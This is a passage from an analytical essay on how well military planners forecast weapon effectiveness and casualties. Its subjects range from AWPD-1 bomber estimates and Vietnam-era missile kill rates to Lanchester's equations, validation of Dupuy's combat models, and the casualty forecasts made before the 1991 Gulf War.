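4. They assumed that aiming errors in war would be 2.25 times larger. Because bombs miss in two directions, the number of bombers needed rises with the square of the error, or about five times. This came to 30 missions by a group of 36 aircraft, or 1,080 bomber flights per target.
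5. They multiplied by 154 targets, such as power stations and oil plants, and assumed that each group would fly eight missions a month for the six months of good weather. The answer was 98 groups with 6,860 bombers.

The planners admitted that they had "only a smattering of facts". The factor of 2.25 came from 15 British attacks on one target.

Despite this, the accuracy estimate held up fairly well. If bombing errors follow a bell curve, the errors the planners expected in wartime amount to an average miss of about 1,000 feet. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of their successors' 1942 plan, used the same figure. The real average in 1943 was 1,200 feet, according to Air Force Magazine (2008). That is 1.2 times the estimate, which raises the number of bombers needed per target by a factor of about 1.4. The assumption that one hit would destroy a target was also less rash than it sounds. The planners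 had a British estimate that about 17 hits would guarantee the destruction of a power station measuring 500 feet by 300. Of 1,080 bombs, about 38 would have landed inside that area with the errors the planners expected, and about 26 with the errors of 1943.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* concludes that the planners' multipliers for accuracy and for losses were both too small. The error on losses mattered more. The planners knew that German fighters had intercepted the new B-17 bombers in British service, and had been able to climb above and catch them each time. They hoped that more guns, more armour and larger numbers would make up for this, but wrote that it was unproven. As a precaution they proposed building 13 escort fighters for trials. In the autumn of 1943 unescorted bombers suffered such heavy losses on deep raids that the Americans stopped the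 raids until long-range fighters could escort them.

Commanders also diverted many of the bombers, although the planners had warned against using them to attack submarine bases. Air Force Magazine notes that in 1943 the American bomber commander in England had to give up aircraft for North Africa and then use more than half of the rest against submarine pens, with little effect. These diversions did not change what one bomber could do on one mission, but they upset a timetable that depended on concentrating the whole force on 154 targets.

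Many British bombers never got near their targets at night, a worse problem that the AWPD-1 arithmetic could not have captured. In the first years of the war, the Royal Air Force judged its night raids on Germany largely by what crews reported. Then it fitted cameras to some of the bombers, and David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 target photographs with the crews' claims. The Butt Report of August 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area, two in five with a full moon, and one in fifteen with a new moon. These figures leave out the crews who never claimed to have attacked.

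A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles. A multiplier for aiming error, such as the American 2.25, assumes that the crew has found the target and misses it by some hundreds of feet. It doesn't account for crews that bomb the wrong town. German fighters had made daylight raids too dangerous, so British bombers flew at night, and the old accuracy figures no longer applied. The Air Ministry had also expected far better aim from the Germans. In 1939 it estimated that a German squadron of 27 aircraft could put 40 tons of bombs into a square a quarter of a mile wide from 20,000 feet. Daylight formations would have bombed more accurately than single aircraft at night, but the gap between that estimate and the British results two years later is still very large.

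### Missiles over Vietnam

Guided missiles should be easier to forecast than bombers, because engineers can fire many of them at target aircraft and count the hits. American fighters over Vietnam mainly used the Sparrow, which homes on radar waves that the launching fighter bounces off the enemy aircraft, and the Sidewinder, which homes on heat. *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, reports that 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16 percent) and 27 of 340 Sparrows (8 percent) hit in Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968.

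In 1968 the US Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out what was wrong. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) contains his team's analysis, which breaks a Sparrow shot into steps that must all succeed. The chance of a successful shot is the product of the chances for the steps:

| Step | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
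|---|---|---|---|
| The fighter's radar system and the missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| The rocket motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| The crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| The fuze sets off the warhead properly | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All steps | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

More than half of the drop in kill probability happened before combat. The probability fell by a factor of 2.5 between the tests of new missiles and ordinary fleet firings over American ranges, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat.

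The first of these losses came mainly from equipment that was too delicate for daily use. The radar system in the newest version of the F-4 fighter ran for only five to ten hours between failures, and its built-in fault finder traced a fault to the right part 18 percent of the time. Missiles also wore out when aircraft carried them on many flights without firing them. The Navy's checks on newly made missiles did not reveal this because, Ault's team wrote, they did not "adequately simulate the 'real world'". Sonar exercises held in good conditions had similarly reassured British naval officers between the wars.

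In combat, the Sparrow's rocket motor failed to fire one time in four. Engineers had designed the missile to slide off a rail, and their adaptation that let the F-4 eject it downwards was unreliable. The other large source of failures was crews firing when the target was too close, too far or at too sharp an angle, but the design made this hard to avoid. The F-4's computer calculated firing distances for large bombers flying high and straight, which the system was built to shoot down, but over Vietnam crews met small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. A Sparrow also took about five seconds to leave the aircraft after the crew committed to the shot, and crews had to look down at the cockpit displays during a fight they could follow only by looking outside. Sidewinder did better, partly because it did not depend on the fighter's radar and was simpler, so that ground crews could test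 its seeker by shining a torch at it.

For a planner, the gap between the test and combat results separates a useful weapon from a nearly useless one. Assuming the shots are independent, a 90 percent chance of a kill takes three missiles at the tested kill probability of 0.57, 17 at the 0.13 found by Ault's team, and 28 at the 0.08 in CSBA's count. An F-4 carried four Sparrows, enough only in the first case. The two combat figures differ because Ault's team and CSBA counted different sets of firings.

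In the autumn of 1968, while Ault's team was working, the Navy fired 12 more Sparrows without shooting anything down. A missile that succeeded 57 percent of the time, as the tests had indicated, would fail 12 times in a row in about one of every 25,000 such series, compared with about one in five for a missile that succeeded 13 percent of the time. A dozen shots are therefore enough to rule out a badly inflated estimate, but too few to show much about whether the true figure is 5 percent or 15.

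Ault found that no single repair would solve the problem. His team wanted the Navy to make existing features reliable instead of adding new ones, maintain the radar properly and give crews more practice firings. They also recommended a training programme in air combat, and in 1969 the Navy opened the school known as Topgun (NDU Press, 2020). Navy crews did much better in 1972, and many writers credit the school. HistoryNet gives a reason to be cautious about comparing them with the Air Force, which is that Navy fighters were freer to attack, while Air Force fighters often had to stay close to the bombers they were escorting. About 65 percent of the Air Force's losses were aircraft on the defensive, compared with 20 percent of the Navy's and Marine Corps's.

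The missiles themselves improved much less than the Navy's results. In 1972 and 1973 the Sparrow's success rate was 11 percent and the Sidewinder's 19 percent, each three points better than in the 1960s. In the Gulf War of 1991, newer versions achieved 51 and 67 percent. The Sparrow had then come close to the 57 percent of the 1960s tests, after more than twenty years and several redesigns. Conditions were also more favorable in 1991, so redesign probably does not explain all of the improvement. But a planner in 1965 needed to know how the missile would perform that year, and the test result was too high by a factor of at least four.

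### A rough calculation that worked

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, made one of the best forecasts of this kind with inputs no better than anyone else's. In a six-volume study published in Russian in 1898, he collected figures on the range, accuracy and rate of fire of the new magazine rifles and quick-firing guns, and compared them with the losses in recent wars. He concluded that men in trenches could now shoot down attackers across a wide stretch of open ground, so armies would have to dig in and neither side could win quickly. "Everybody will be entrenched in the next war," he told the British journalist W. T. Stead. By the end of 1914, the armies on the western front were entrenched from the North Sea to Switzerland.

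Bloch's conclusion could be right even with large errors in his numbers. Rowland's riflemen were many times less effective in battle than on the range, but they would still have been deadly to a line of men walking towards them without cover. A forecast that depends only on one quantity being much larger than another can be off by a factor of three or five and still be right. The British casualty forecast had no such margin for error, because officials needed to know how many beds and graves to prepare.

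Bloch was wrong about what would follow from the deadlock. He thought a long war would bankrupt and starve the countries fighting it, so a great war had become impossible except as a form of suicide, and he hoped governments would see this and give up war. They went to war in 1914 anyway, then borrowed, rationed and kept armies in the field for more than four years. Hunger and revolution did take Russia out of the war and helped to defeat Germany, so he was partly right about how it would end. But he underestimated how long states could endure and how far armies would adapt. By 1918, new artillery methods, infantry tactics and tanks had restored some movement in the west. In the east, where fewer men held longer fronts, the deadlock had never been as complete.

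### Whether a weapon will arrive at all

Bloch wrote about weapons that already existed, but armies also have to guess which weapons will exist in twenty or thirty years, since a major weapon system can take two decades to develop. Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested such forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the land warfare of 2020, written between 1991 and 2000 by five authors or groups. Ten senior army scientists then judged, from public information, how far each had come true. A statement scored 1 if the system it described was on sale, in use even experimentally, or built and proven in tests in any technologically advanced country. It scored 0 if it was wrong, with partial scores in between.

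The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about information technologies averaged 0.87, with the highest scores for sensors (0.95) and cyber and electronic warfare (0.94). Those about physical technologies averaged 0.65, and forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored 0.50. An earlier study by Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half of the others. Albright explained that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

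Fye and colleagues found much lower accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted year, equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. By that test, only 14 percent of forecasts for 11 years ahead or more succeeded. Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap, because Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which may have lowered the scores of cautious forecasters.

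Their score of 0.76 has no rival forecast to compare it with, so it is unclear how much skill it represents. Nearly all the statements predicted that something would arrive, so a forecaster who said that every weapon then under study would exist by 2020 might have scored about as well. The list also contains contradictory predictions. One author wrote that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while another predicted one on an aircraft.

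Kott and Perconti deliberately did not assess whether a weapon would work in war, because wars depend on politics as well as technology. By their standard, a 1940s forecast that fighters would carry radar-guided missiles by 1965 would have been fully correct, since fighters carried the Sparrow by then. They also could not count weapons that nobody had forecast. They considered this their most serious limitation, because an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may first meet it in enemy hands. American officers were in that position with the Long Lance torpedo, which their 1936 game rules did not include.

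## Calculating losses: combat models tested on past battles

A kill probability describes a single shot. To forecast a battle, an analyst must also calculate losses when thousands of weapons on both sides are firing and each loss leaves fewer to fire back. Combat models do this, and many grew out of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 in a book about aircraft.

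### Lanchester's square law

Suppose two forces, A and B, are fighting. Write b for the number of A's soldiers that one soldier of B puts out of action each day, and a for the number of B's soldiers that one soldier of A puts out of action. These are the lethality coefficients. If all the soldiers can see and aim at the enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB

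dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Adding up both sides from the starting numbers A₀ and B₀ gives:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

If A wins, the fight ends when B reaches zero, and the number of A's soldiers still standing is:

A = √(A₀² − (b/a) × B₀²)

Numbers count for more than quality here. Doubling a force's size multiplies its fighting strength by four, while doubling its lethality only doubles it.

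If 1,000 soldiers fight 700 of equal quality, the larger force has √(1,000,000 − 490,000), or 714, left when it has destroyed the smaller one. If the smaller force is twice as lethal, the larger one still wins, but with only 141 left. Raising the smaller force's lethality by another 5 percent, to 2.1 times that of the larger, reverses the result. Its fighting strength is then 2.1 × 490,000, or 1,029,000, against 1,000,000, and it wins with about 118 soldiers left.

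Nobody knows the lethality of a new weapon to within 5 percent before its first battle. The Sparrow missile's kill probability in tests was at least four times what it achieved in Vietnam. An error that large is less likely to change the predicted winner when the sides are very unequal. Against 1,000 soldiers, each soldier in a force of 300 would have to be 11 times as lethal for the battle to be a draw. But the forecast of the winner's losses can still be badly wrong.

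The analyst also has to choose the right equation. Lanchester's second equation, the linear law, covers one-on-one duels and fire into an area where the gunners can't pick out targets. Under this law, a side's losses depend on both sides' numbers multiplied together, and the outcome no longer depends on the squares of those numbers. If 1,000 fight 700 and each of the 700 is twice as lethal, the linear law has the smaller force winning with 200 left. *Models, Data, and War* (1980), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the two laws for 20 NATO tanks facing 60 from the Warsaw Pact. To draw, each NATO tank has to be three times as lethal as a Warsaw Pact tank under the linear law and nine times as lethal under the square law. A new weapon can change which law applies, for instance by letting gunners aim at single vehicles in an area they used to shell blindly.

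According to the Dupuy Institute, Lanchester meant his equations as an abstract description of air combat and did not think they applied to ground combat. American analysts nevertheless built them into their models of land war in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

The first well-known test, Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), fitted the square law to the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. The Americans landed about 73,000 troops in the first week against 21,500 Japanese, and after 36 days almost no organised defenders were left. Engel had daily figures for the Americans but only starting and final figures for the Japanese. He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths, which gave 0.0106 Japanese lost per American per day. He then used the law itself to work out how many Japanese were left each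 day, and from that he calculated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day. He used these two numbers to draw a curve of American strength and judged by eye that it matched the record.

Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, measured the fit with R², which is 1 when a model reproduces the data perfectly. Engel's curve scored 0.994. The linear law scored 0.903, and a "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.941. Stymfal also tried many mixtures of these laws and found a fairly wide range that scored above 0.99. The Iwo Jima data therefore support the square law but leave many alternatives possible. Engel's curve still fit well after Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, revised the landing figures.

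The test was easier than a score of 0.994 suggests. Engel calculated both coefficients from the total losses, so his curve was bound to end near the correct figure, and only its shape before then was tested. He also calculated the daily Japanese figures from the law he was testing. When Stymfal calculated the Japanese soldiers' lethality separately for each day, he found that it varied widely and tended to fall, although the law assumes it is constant.

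A forecaster in January 1945 would have had most trouble estimating the coefficients. By Engel's numbers, each Japanese soldier, dug into caves and concrete, was about five times as effective as each American. With that ratio, and with all 73,000 Americans ashore from the start, the square law gives about 18,600 American losses. A forecaster who assumed equal effectiveness would have predicted about 3,200. The Americans had underestimated how rough the island was and how stubbornly the garrison would fight, so they had little reason to guess a ratio of five to one.

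Later tests used daily records for both sides, and the fit was worse. In the 1990s Bracken fitted the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign, Germany's last large offensive in the west, which began in December 1944. He found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker then used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither law fitted. In Fricker's best version, a side's losses rose with the cube of its own strength and did not depend on the enemy's strength. This is hard to believe as a description of how soldiers get shot, though it may reflect the fact that armies lose most on the days when they commit the most forces. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, and Stymfal both summarise Bracken's and Fricker's work.

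Tests on the 1943 battle of Kursk, between Germany and the Soviet Union, were no more conclusive. Clemens got the best results from the logarithmic law, while Lucas and Dinges got theirs from the linear law after splitting the battle into phases. When Lucas and Turkes tested the basic laws on Kursk and the Ardennes together, none fitted well or consistently did better than the others.

Hartley and Helmbold tested the square law on the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War and, unlike most of these tests, compared it with a simpler model. The law failed with fixed coefficients. It did better when they treated the campaign as three separate battles, but no better than a model that ignored the enemy's numbers and assumed each side lost a constant number of soldiers per day in each battle.

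Poor records are part of the reason the equations fit past battles badly. Helmbold (1993), in *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations*, listed five databases' figures for Antietam, a battle of the American Civil War. Their figures for the size of the Union army range from 60,000 to 90,000, a difference that changes the army's calculated fighting strength by a factor of 2.25 under the square law. The equations would probably still fit badly with better data, because real commanders hold units back, move them and break off the fight, while in the basic equations everyone shoots all the time.

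### From weapon scores to Dupuy's model

Lanchester's basic equations also treat every soldier on a side as identical. Armies mix rifles, tanks and howitzers, so many analysts convert them all into a single measure, the firepower score. For a board game about NATO and Russia, RAND scored individual weapons, added up the scores for the equipment in each type of unit, and adjusted the totals for training and supply, according to a description that the Dupuy Institute reprints.

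A unit's calculated strength can depend heavily on the score given to one new weapon. In an example with invented scores, a battalion has 500 rifles worth 1 point each, 30 tanks worth 60 each and 10 howitzers worth 40 each, for a total of 2,700 points. Adding 100 attack drones makes the battalion 11 percent stronger if each drone is worth 3 points, but twice as strong if each is worth 27.

Trevor Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model, or QJM, starts from scores like these and adds the circumstances of the battle and the quality of the armies. It works in five steps:

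1. Give each weapon a lethality score, based on such things as its rate of fire, range and accuracy.
2. Add up the scores on each side and adjust them for conditions such as terrain, weather, prepared defences and surprise.
3. Multiply each side's total by its combat effectiveness value, or CEV, which stands for training, leadership, morale and everything else that makes one army fight better than another with the same equipment.
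4. Divide the attacker's total by the defender's. If the answer is clearly above 1, the attacker should win.
5. Use that ratio to estimate the casualties, the tank losses and how far the attacker advances.

The analysts work backwards from a battle to get the combat effectiveness value (CEV). They rate how well each side did at its mission on a ten-point scale, and combine this with the ground gained and the casualties inflicted. If the weapon scores and conditions favoured the attacker by 1.5 to 1 but the two sides did equally well, the defenders get a CEV of 1.5. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that this in effect measures the gap between the model's prediction and the real result. Troop quality accounts for some of that gap, but bad weapon scores, missing factors or luck may also contribute, and the method cannot separate them.

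### The tests of Dupuy's model

*Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2010) gives the history of the tests. Lawrence runs the Dupuy Institute, which sells the model. Dupuy's organisation built the QJM on 60 engagements from the Second World War, and in 1973 tested it on 21 others and reported 95 percent accuracy. It then tested the model on all 52 significant engagements of the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 and reported more than 90 percent accuracy.

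In 1979 the organisation tested an improved version on 66 engagements, and the model picked the right winner in about 85 percent of them. Its error was 15 percent for the rate of advance, up to 40 percent for casualties and about 80 percent for tank losses. Except for tank losses, these results roughly meet the standard Dupuy later proposed, which was four winners out of five and average losses within a factor of 1.5. The organisation explained that the model consistently underestimated tank losses because the inputs counted all armoured vehicles while the recorded losses counted only tanks. This explanation is puzzling, because that mismatch should have made the estimates too high.

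Most of the 66 engagements were not a fair test. Thirty-five were among the 81 that the organisation had already used to build and check the model. Another 26 came from the 1973 war, and the organisation had probably run most of those before, since it had already worked through all 33 of that war's significant engagements. Only the other five, from the Second World War, were clearly new.

Lawrence, who defends the model, concedes that Dupuy's own staff did the tests and published the data and some of the results but no formal report. He also suspects that the percentages from 1973 describe the model after its builders had corrected it based on the same tests, and that nobody checked the corrected model against the earlier battles.

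In 1990 Dupuy and the mathematician James Taylor turned the QJM into the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM), which treats time as continuous. That December, Dupuy's organisation used it to forecast American losses in the coming Gulf War. Dupuy and Taylor also changed the scoring of armoured vehicles to suit modern tanks. The new scores undervalued Second World War tanks by about 75 percent relative to other weapons of that war, so the institute kept the old scores for old wars and used the new ones for modern wars. A model updated for new technology may therefore no longer fit the past battles that gave people confidence in it.

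The most careful test, in 1996 and 1997, used 76 battalion-sized engagements from 1918 onwards. The testers first ran each battle with both sides at the same combat effectiveness value (CEV), then ran it again with a CEV derived from the result. The first run is closer to a forecast because it uses no information about the battle's outcome. The table compares it with always predicting that the larger side wins. Some of the counts are calculated from the institute's percentages and its list of failures.

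| Period | Battles | Larger side won | Model right, both sides equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Second World War | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| After 1945 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| All | 76 | 51 | 52 |

Overall, the model beat the rule of betting on the larger side by one battle, a skill of about 0.04. The rule did better for the two world wars, and the model did much better after 1945. Lawrence suspects that the choice of battles explains the difference between the periods. The post-1945 sample includes several battles that smaller, better-trained forces won, so the rule was bound to do badly.

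On the second run the model got 84 percent of the winners right, and 97 percent for the battles after 1945, but the CEV it used for each battle came from that same battle. Lawrence wrote at the time that this would make the effort "meaningless" unless an army's CEV stayed fairly steady from one battle to the next.

The CEV was sometimes consistent from one battle to the next. In four battles of the Falklands War of 1982, the British had CEVs of 2.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 1.9 against the Argentines, so a planner could have estimated about 2 from the first two battles and been right about the others. The CEV varied much more at Belleau Wood in June 1918, where the German defenders had a CEV of 2.3 against the US Marines in one attack and the Marines had 1.4 against the Germans in another. The Marines' relative quality thus changed by a factor of more than three between the two attacks, which is hard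 to explain by training or morale. In four other battles, the model's first run picked the correct winner but its second run got the result wrong, because the CEV that improved the casualty figures made its other results less accurate.

The casualty forecasts needed more corrections. The testers first multiplied all First World War losses by four, because they knew the model would not fit otherwise. The model still underestimated casualties in short fights and in most battles against Japanese and Vietnamese communist forces. At Tu-Vu, in Indochina, it predicted 208 casualties for the attacking Viet Minh, who suffered 1,200, nearly six times as many. The institute then added a correction for short battles and a multiplier of 2.5 for armies that put the mission far above their own losses. It had derived the multiplier from seven battles with the Japanese and was surprised that it worked about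 as well for the Vietnamese, a small success at prediction.

The Dupuy Institute reported that, after these corrections, forecasts of the attacker's losses were within 5 percentage points of the actual figure in 60 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the period. This measure is lenient when losses are small. A forecast of 2 percent when the real figure was 1 percent counts as a hit, although it is wrong by a factor of 2, which would matter to a hospital planner. The institute chose percentage points because a ratio would treat this error as equal to forecasting 20 percent when the real figure was 10 percent.

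The testers also changed how they counted the Milan, a fairly new guided anti-tank missile. After earlier trouble with the battle of Goose Green, they classed it as an infantry weapon in all the Falklands battles. The British had fired Milans at trenches and bunkers, and a score based on killing tanks doesn't capture that use. The Dupuy Institute itself called the change a "cheat". The adjustment is reasonable, but making it required knowing how the soldiers had used the missile.

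Lawrence's main reply to the critics is that the test of 1996 and 1997 was as independent as an in-house test can be. Several historians had collected the data for other purposes, nobody adjusted the model beforehand, and the institute published everything. One person ran the model and another judged the results. Neither had helped to design it, and Dupuy had died in 1995, before the test. Outsiders have also checked parts of the test, including Niklas Zetterling of the Swedish War College, who went back to the original records for about 15 battles in Italy. In a later comparison of six ways to estimate casualties in 22 battles, the TNDM did as well as or better than the others.

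These replies answer the charge of carelessness better than the charge about the CEVs. For a 2005 test on Kursk battles, the institute set the gap in quality between Germans and Soviets at 2.5, then raised it to 3.0 for the next tests, partly because of the first test's results. Analysts can't make this kind of adjustment for two armies that have never fought each other, because they have no past results to learn from.

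### Official models

Lawrence also replies that the alternatives are worse. He writes that most combat models in use at the US Defense Department have never been validated, and that he knows of none validated more than once. He has a competing product to sell, but people without one have made similar criticisms for decades. In 1975 John Stockfisch of RAND called for a major shift of talent from building models to basic empirical work, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). In 1980 GAO reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles and called the scientific understanding of war "relatively primitive". It warned that an analysis could look scientific without having passed any scientific test.

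GAO (1987) then examined three simulations that the Army was using to judge new air defence weapons, the DIVAD gun and the Stinger missile. It scored them on 14 factors and found that their main shared weakness was little evidence that anyone had compared their results with field tests, past battles or other models. One simulation could not properly represent a battle as large or as long as the DIVAD gun was meant to fight. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations but objected to drawing general conclusions from three cases, and GAO replied that it had not meant to.

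The best-known criticism, *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), drew on a workshop of people who had built and used military models. They thought the Pentagon was spending heavily on computers and networks while many of the underlying models rested on "a base of sand". Sponsors often accepted a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Detailed models produced loss rates far higher than any in history. Officers learned from computer games that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise and fast movement. In 1989, analysts' estimates of the minimum number of divisions NATO needed to hold its front ranged from 15 to 45.

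Davis and Blumenthal praised Dupuy as the leader in using history to inform models, but they also argued that battles make sense only after adjusting for terrain, preparation and fighting quality. They noted that nobody may know these adjustments in advance, so models are sometimes better at describing a past battle than at predicting the next one, which limits what Dupuy could achieve. Yigit found in data on 660 battles that an attacker's chance of winning rises with the force ratio, so Davis and Blumenthal went too far in arguing that raw force ratios explain nothing about who wins.

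Some models are unstable even when the inputs are right. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos, and Combat Models* (1991), the RAND researchers Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa gave each side in a very simple model, built on Lanchester's equations, a rule for calling up reserves. Adding troops to one side could then turn its victory into a defeat. In an invented example, Blue has 400 soldiers against 600. The program compares the two sides once, before the fighting starts, and sends Blue 300 reserves if the enemy outnumbers it by at least 1.5 to 1. Under Lanchester's square law, Blue's 700 then beat the 600 with about 360 left. If Blue starts with 410 instead, the ratio is 1.46 to 1, no reserves come, and Blue loses everyone. Real commanders are less rigid, but large simulations contain many thresholds of this kind, and an analyst who runs one only once can't tell whether the result depends on narrowly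 reaching or missing a threshold.

Outsiders can sometimes test a single rule from an official model. RAND's theatre models used a version of the old three-to-one rule of thumb for attacks. It assumed that at this ratio, in mixed terrain and against prepared defences, both sides lose the same fraction of their troops. The Dupuy Institute examined 98 division-level engagements fought at about three to one, without sorting them by terrain or defences. In 71 of them, the attackers lost less than half the fraction that the defenders lost, and in only 19 were the two fractions close to equal. The sample included only 14 attacks by armies using Soviet methods, and eight of them were among those 19. The rule may have suited a Soviet attack on NATO, the war RAND's analysts originally had in mind, but it would exaggerate American losses in an American attack.

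Lawrence tells two second-hand stories about the effects of such errors. His father worked in the 1970s at the Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, where one model fired the longest-range weapons first. The winning strategy in the model was to build an army of eight-inch howitzers and destroy the Warsaw Pact's forces before they came within range to fire back. Lawrence also heard that before the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's staff doubled the agency's estimate of the ammunition needed, then shipped at least ten times what the troops used. If that is right, the agency's estimate was at least five times too high.

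Three official analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, disputed the general criticism in the journal *Phalanx* in December 2018, writing that the military's combat simulations meet strict Defense Department standards for validation. According to the Dupuy Institute, their article was partly a reply to the institute's own post on the base of sand. Both sides may be right, because a model can pass an official review even if no one has compared it with a battle. Davis and Blumenthal had already complained that organisations confuse approval with validation. Much of the evidence that would settle the matter is not public.

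*Defense Analysis* (2023), a later GAO report, reviewed wargames, which GAO treats as separate from modelling, and did not test any combat model. It found that no office oversees all of the Defense Department's wargames, that organisations often can't see each other's data, and that there are no standard qualifications for the people who run the games. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling.

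In May 2023 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E*, listed the problems of using simulations to judge weapons beyond the conditions of live tests, including the risk that the models would still be wrong after rigorous work. Past battles offer one of the few outside checks, and the Army has had the data to use them. Lawrence helped to compile two large databases, on the Ardennes and on Kursk, and the Army's models were supposed to be tested against the Ardennes data. Students and academics have used both databases to test Lanchester's equations, but Lawrence says that nobody ever used the Kursk data to validate a combat model. He turned that data into a book.

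## Forecasting a whole war with new weapons: the Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out in early 1991. Before the fighting started, military staffs and private analysts estimated how many Americans the war would kill or wound, and several published their numbers. Much of the American equipment was new to large-scale war, including the M1A1 tank, whose thermal sights detect heat through dust and darkness. The war began on 17 January 1991 with 38 days of bombing. The ground attack followed on 24 February and lasted 100 hours.

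### The Army's estimate

The US Third Army planned the Army's part of the ground war. According to Anderson, its work began in November 1989, when General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander for the Middle East, asked for a new plan to defend Saudi Arabia against Iraq. Planners tested the plan in a computerised exercise called Internal Look, which ended on 28 July 1990, five days before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Schwarzkopf then ran simulations daily and had run hundreds by January. One run gave 10,000 Americans killed and 35,000 wounded, and another gave 30,000 casualties in the first twenty days.

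Planners could also estimate losses from tables in an Army manual, by looking up the type of operation and multiplying the number of troops by a daily percentage. For a division attacking a fortified zone, the table gives battle losses of 6.3 percent on the first day and 3.2 percent on each later day, or about 19 percent over five days. At those rates, six divisions of 17,500 soldiers each would lose about 20,000. The Army forecast the same number for the first five days, though its planners may have reached it another way.

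The percentages came mainly from the First World War and Korea. The table had no entry for the enemy, so an officer using it would get the same loss estimate against Iraqi conscripts as against the best Soviet troops. A separate table of force ratios counted enemy units and equipment, but it treated an Iraqi division with Soviet tanks as equal to a Soviet division.

Major General Steven Arnold, the Third Army's operations officer, expected a ground war of three to four weeks, five to seven times as long as it lasted. This error was much smaller than the one on casualties. Anderson suggests this was because the Army's tables for rates of advance drew on Trevor Dupuy's research.

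Other official numbers were just as high. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) lists a September press report that predicted 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded, an Army personnel document that expected about 40,000 losses, and a December briefing to the defence secretary that gave 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 deaths. The early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by one Army corps and a Marine force. Partly because it feared the casualties, the Bush administration approved a different plan, which sent two Army corps round the Iraqi flank. The early estimates therefore helped to prevent the attack they described, much as British fear of the bomber led to the evacuation that saved lives in 1940. The change of plan does not excuse the forecast of 20,000 casualties in five days, which the Army's personnel staff was still giving in mid-February,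 long after the change.

### The public forecasts

Dupuy forecast the war in public three times, in a book of December 1990, in testimony to a House committee on 13 December, and in a second book published four days before the bombing began. He worked from press reports of an Iraqi army of 480,000 men, an American force of 310,000 and an allied force of 125,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) reprints his casualty estimates for five possible plans. Including his margin of error of 50 percent either way, they range from a few hundred, if bombing alone made Iraq surrender, to 16,645 for a frontal assault.

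That range covers almost any outcome, so anyone scoring Dupuy's forecasts has to pick one number. According to Anderson, Dupuy told Congress in December that casualties would not exceed 2,000, then forecast 3,337, including 590 deaths, in the January book. But Dupuy's *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991), written three weeks after the war, gives the forecast for his preferred plan as 5,759 casualties, including 1,154 deaths.

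Three academic analysts also published estimates. Barry Posen of MIT started from Allied casualty rates in Normandy in 1944 and Israeli rates in 1967 and 1973. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used his own combat model. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago used no model. The table gives American losses only.

| Forecast | Killed and wounded | Killed | Length of ground war |
|---|---|---|---|
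| Army staffs | 20,000 in five days | | 21 to 28 days |
| Posen, November | 4,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 at the low end | about 20 days |
| Epstein, December | 3,000 to 16,000 | 1,049 to 4,136 | 15 to 21 days |
| Dupuy, January | 3,337 or 5,759 | 590 or 1,154 | 10 to 14 days |
| Mearsheimer, January and February | | under 1,000 | under a week |
| Outcome | 615 | 148 | 4 days and 4 hours |

Some public estimates were higher. Gene La Rocque, a retired admiral, testified that he expected 45,000 American casualties (Los Angeles Times, 1990), the same total as in the worst run of Internal Look.

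### Scoring the forecasts

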